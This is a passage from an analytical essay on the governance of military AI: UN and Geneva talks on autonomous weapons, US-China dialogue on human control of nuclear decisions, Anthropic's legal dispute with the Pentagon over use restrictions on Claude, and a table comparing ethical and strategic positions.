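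None of these texts was binding, so a government could have signed and still built whatever it wanted. The necessity argument is therefore a weak reason for refusing to sign. The main benefit of refusing is that the government avoids embarrassment if it later acts against the text.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Two years later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

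Under Wertheimer's test, a rule of just war must be one that we can reasonably hope most states will one day accept. These votes suggest that a rule on autonomous weapons would pass. However, many of the 163 states would give up little, because they have no such weapons. Ukraine's position is stronger evidence, because it is using drones to fight an invasion and would have a lot to give up. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have allowed a new protocol in Geneva.

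### Two more years in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

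Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. It doesn't list China, but the list may be incomplete. According to diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings.

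On 21 November, the delegates gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and Human Rights Watch complained that governments were "pushing the can down the road".

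After more than a decade of discussion, states have agreed to draft a text, so Nakamitsu has a point. But they did not promise to stop fielding autonomous weapons while the experts work. Some governments blocked a binding mandate this year, and they can still block a binding text in 2028.

The consensus rule would make agreement hard even without determined opponents. If each of the convention's 128 member states were 99 per cent likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 per cent. Willing governments can negotiate outside the convention, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave it.

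The Red Cross's proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and it would restrict the rest. A ship's automatic missile defence could remain legal, which answers the common objection that a treaty would leave sailors defenceless. A government that rejects this version must argue instead that its rival would cheat, or that it needs machines that choose people to attack.

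Cheating is a serious worry, but a treaty could still help a state that expects some of it. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal gangs may get hold of them. A ban wouldn't stop a gang from modifying a commercial drone, but fewer factories would make purpose-built ones. The United States, Russia and China would all benefit from that, even while they distrusted each other.

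### What Washington and Beijing might both accept

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had been reluctant to do so. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (July 2024) explained that the United States had already made the promise twice in 2022, once alone and once with Britain and France, so Chinese officials could suspect Washington of coaxing them into a commitment while offering nothing new in return.

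The two countries may have agreed in the end because each is safer if the other keeps the promise, and neither wanted to break it. The pledge covers only the decision to launch. It doesn't cover the software used to warn a leader that missiles are coming, or software that might find the other side's submarines. Either could leave a human in charge of the decision but with only a few minutes to make it.

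On 30 June 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reported that Geiss saw broad agreement that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI must stay out of nuclear command. Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said he wished the United States and China would discuss it. The two governments could do so in the dialogue on AI that they agreed on in 2026.

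Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. Sisson explains in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together since October 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American author's and a Chinese author's views of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. This pairing suggests that a useful test for any proposal is whether an official in each capital could defend it at home without first accepting the other side's view of who is to blame for the race.

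Common definitions could help prevent disputes over agreements on military AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that Chinese and American experts have not finished a shared glossary, and that the Chinese use the phrase "meaningful human control" while the Americans avoid it. A promise of human control might mean that an officer must approve every strike, or only that she can call back a drone swarm. If each side interprets the promise differently, each may sincerely accuse the other of cheating.

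Better training for commanders would also pass. The same article recommends it, and either country could start without the other. An officer who knows when to distrust his software helps his own army and is less likely to start a war over a false alarm.

Geiss's moratorium would be harder to achieve because it would stop each side from doing something it might want to do, and inspectors would need to look inside secret programmes to enforce it. The US government would reject a promise not to seek superiority, because its official strategy is to achieve dominance.

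The two governments could therefore agree most easily on steps that don't limit their weapons. Such steps may still be useful groundwork. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) accept that some features of AI make it hard to control, but recommend measures that states can take now to improve the chances of arms control later.

Even cooperation can become a form of competition. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged the Trump administration to lead in shaping how armed forces use AI because this would give Washington leverage over Beijing. That argument may persuade an administration with little interest in treaties, but a Chinese official who reads it will be more suspicious of the next American proposal.

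### A supplier says no

Anthropic soon resisted Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" of the AI he buys. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the armed forces analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

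In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

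Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock that Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to national security.

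Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the Friday, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a post that afternoon, which Anthropic (2026) attached to its petition to an appeals court, Hegseth called the company's behaviour "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He barred every military contractor from doing business with it. Five days later, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract terms, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

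### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Lin ruled for the company. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

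In September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was such manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the free-speech claim because they concluded that the Pentagon had responded to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reported.

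The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think Congress had meant to penalise "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). A contractor that tells its customer what a product is not for, as Anthropic did, differs from a saboteur, who hides what he has done to it.

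On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael hasn't softened his position, and Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

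### Who may refuse to take part?

The courts were deciding what two statutes and the Constitution allow, not whether Anthropic was morally entitled to set its limits. On the moral question, the two sides disagree about less than their language suggests. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin and Amodei both accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The two sides disagree about whether a company may sell with conditions, and what the government may do to a company that tries.

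The think tank objects that a supplier can't build itself into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection would be strong if commanders had to ask Anthropic's permission during a battle. Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed something similar in December 2025, when they said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. No army could depend on such an arrangement. But the restrictions themselves were in the contract, so the military knew about them before any operation, and Anthropic had no means of enforcing them during one.

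Anthropic's two restrictions also need different defences. It refuses autonomous warfare because Claude isn't reliable enough, which its developers are well placed to judge. That reason should no longer apply if tests show that a later model is reliable. It refuses mass surveillance because of a view about what the law ought to forbid. The company has no special authority on that question, but it can decline without any, just as a nurse can refuse to assist at an execution without claiming the power to abolish the death penalty.

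A company consists of people who have consciences, even though it has none itself. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a group of Catholic theologians told the appeals court that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching. The position matches Leo's demand that a person keep control of lethal force.

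If several leading laboratories had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would probably have had to bargain. A sceptic may doubt that the refusal achieved anything, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Like the necessity argument for states, this objection relies on the assumption that the others' choices are fixed.

The blacklisting of Anthropic makes firms less likely to refuse the government in future. A firm that risked only a $200 million contract might stand by its principles. But Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, and few boards would accept a loss of that size. The government is entitled to choose its suppliers, but making refusal ruinous goes beyond that. It also deprives the government of warnings from the engineers who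 know most about how the software fails.

Anthropic's limits are also narrower than the dispute suggests. The armed forces used Claude to help with targeting on the first day of the war with Iran, but this was not autonomous warfare because people approved the strikes. A restriction on "fully autonomous" weapons still allows a person to approve a machine's suggestions too quickly to check them. The ban put forward by China's diplomats has the same problem, because it stops applying once a weapon has an off switch.

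### What each position would advise

Each position in the dispute leads to its own advice on these decisions. Some of this advice depends on facts that could turn out differently, and its supporters should be able to say which facts those are.

| Position | Develop military AI? | How fast? | Which limits? | What evidence should change the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive realists, such as Mearsheimer | Yes, and take the lead if the cost is bearable | Fast enough to stay ahead | Few, and none that would give up a lead | Rivals erase each lead within months, or the race makes an attack on the country more likely |
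| Defensive realists, such as Glaser | Yes, enough to be secure | Slowly if the rival probably wants only security | Those that inspectors can check | The rival turns out to want conquest, or striking first turns out to win |
| Supporters of a democratic lead, such as Amodei | Yes | Fast enough to lead, with time left for safety | No chips for adversaries, and no AI-powered repression by members of the coalition | The leading democracy misuses its lead, or China matches every acceleration |
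| Just war theorists who accept preparation, such as Regan and Davidovic | Yes, to protect people | After testing, and in restricted versions first | Legal review, restraint towards rivals, agreed red lines | An attack is close, or the tests reveal faults that threaten bystanders |
| Defenders of precise weapons, such as Arkin | Yes, perhaps as a duty | For Arkin, only once the weapons reduce civilian deaths | A moratorium until then, and narrow tasks afterwards | Mistakes per strike fall, but total civilian deaths rise |
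| Defenders of deterrence by denial | Yes, enough to defeat an attack | When the force works and the rival can see that it does | No automatic retaliation, and no threat to the rival's nuclear deterrent | The rival arms out of fear of the force, or can defeat it |
| Leo XIV | Only for strict self-defence | Never too fast for moral judgement | Human control of lethal force, and a binding treaty | Accuracy would not change his view of machines that kill, but cheating could change what he asks of a threatened state |
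| Hegseth's strategy | Yes, for dominance | New models within 30 days | Existing law only | Faults cost more than delay, which the strategy doesn't order anyone to measure |
| China's official position | Yes, without seeking "absolute" advantage | Not stated | A ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons | Not stated, though American acceptance of a limit would test it |
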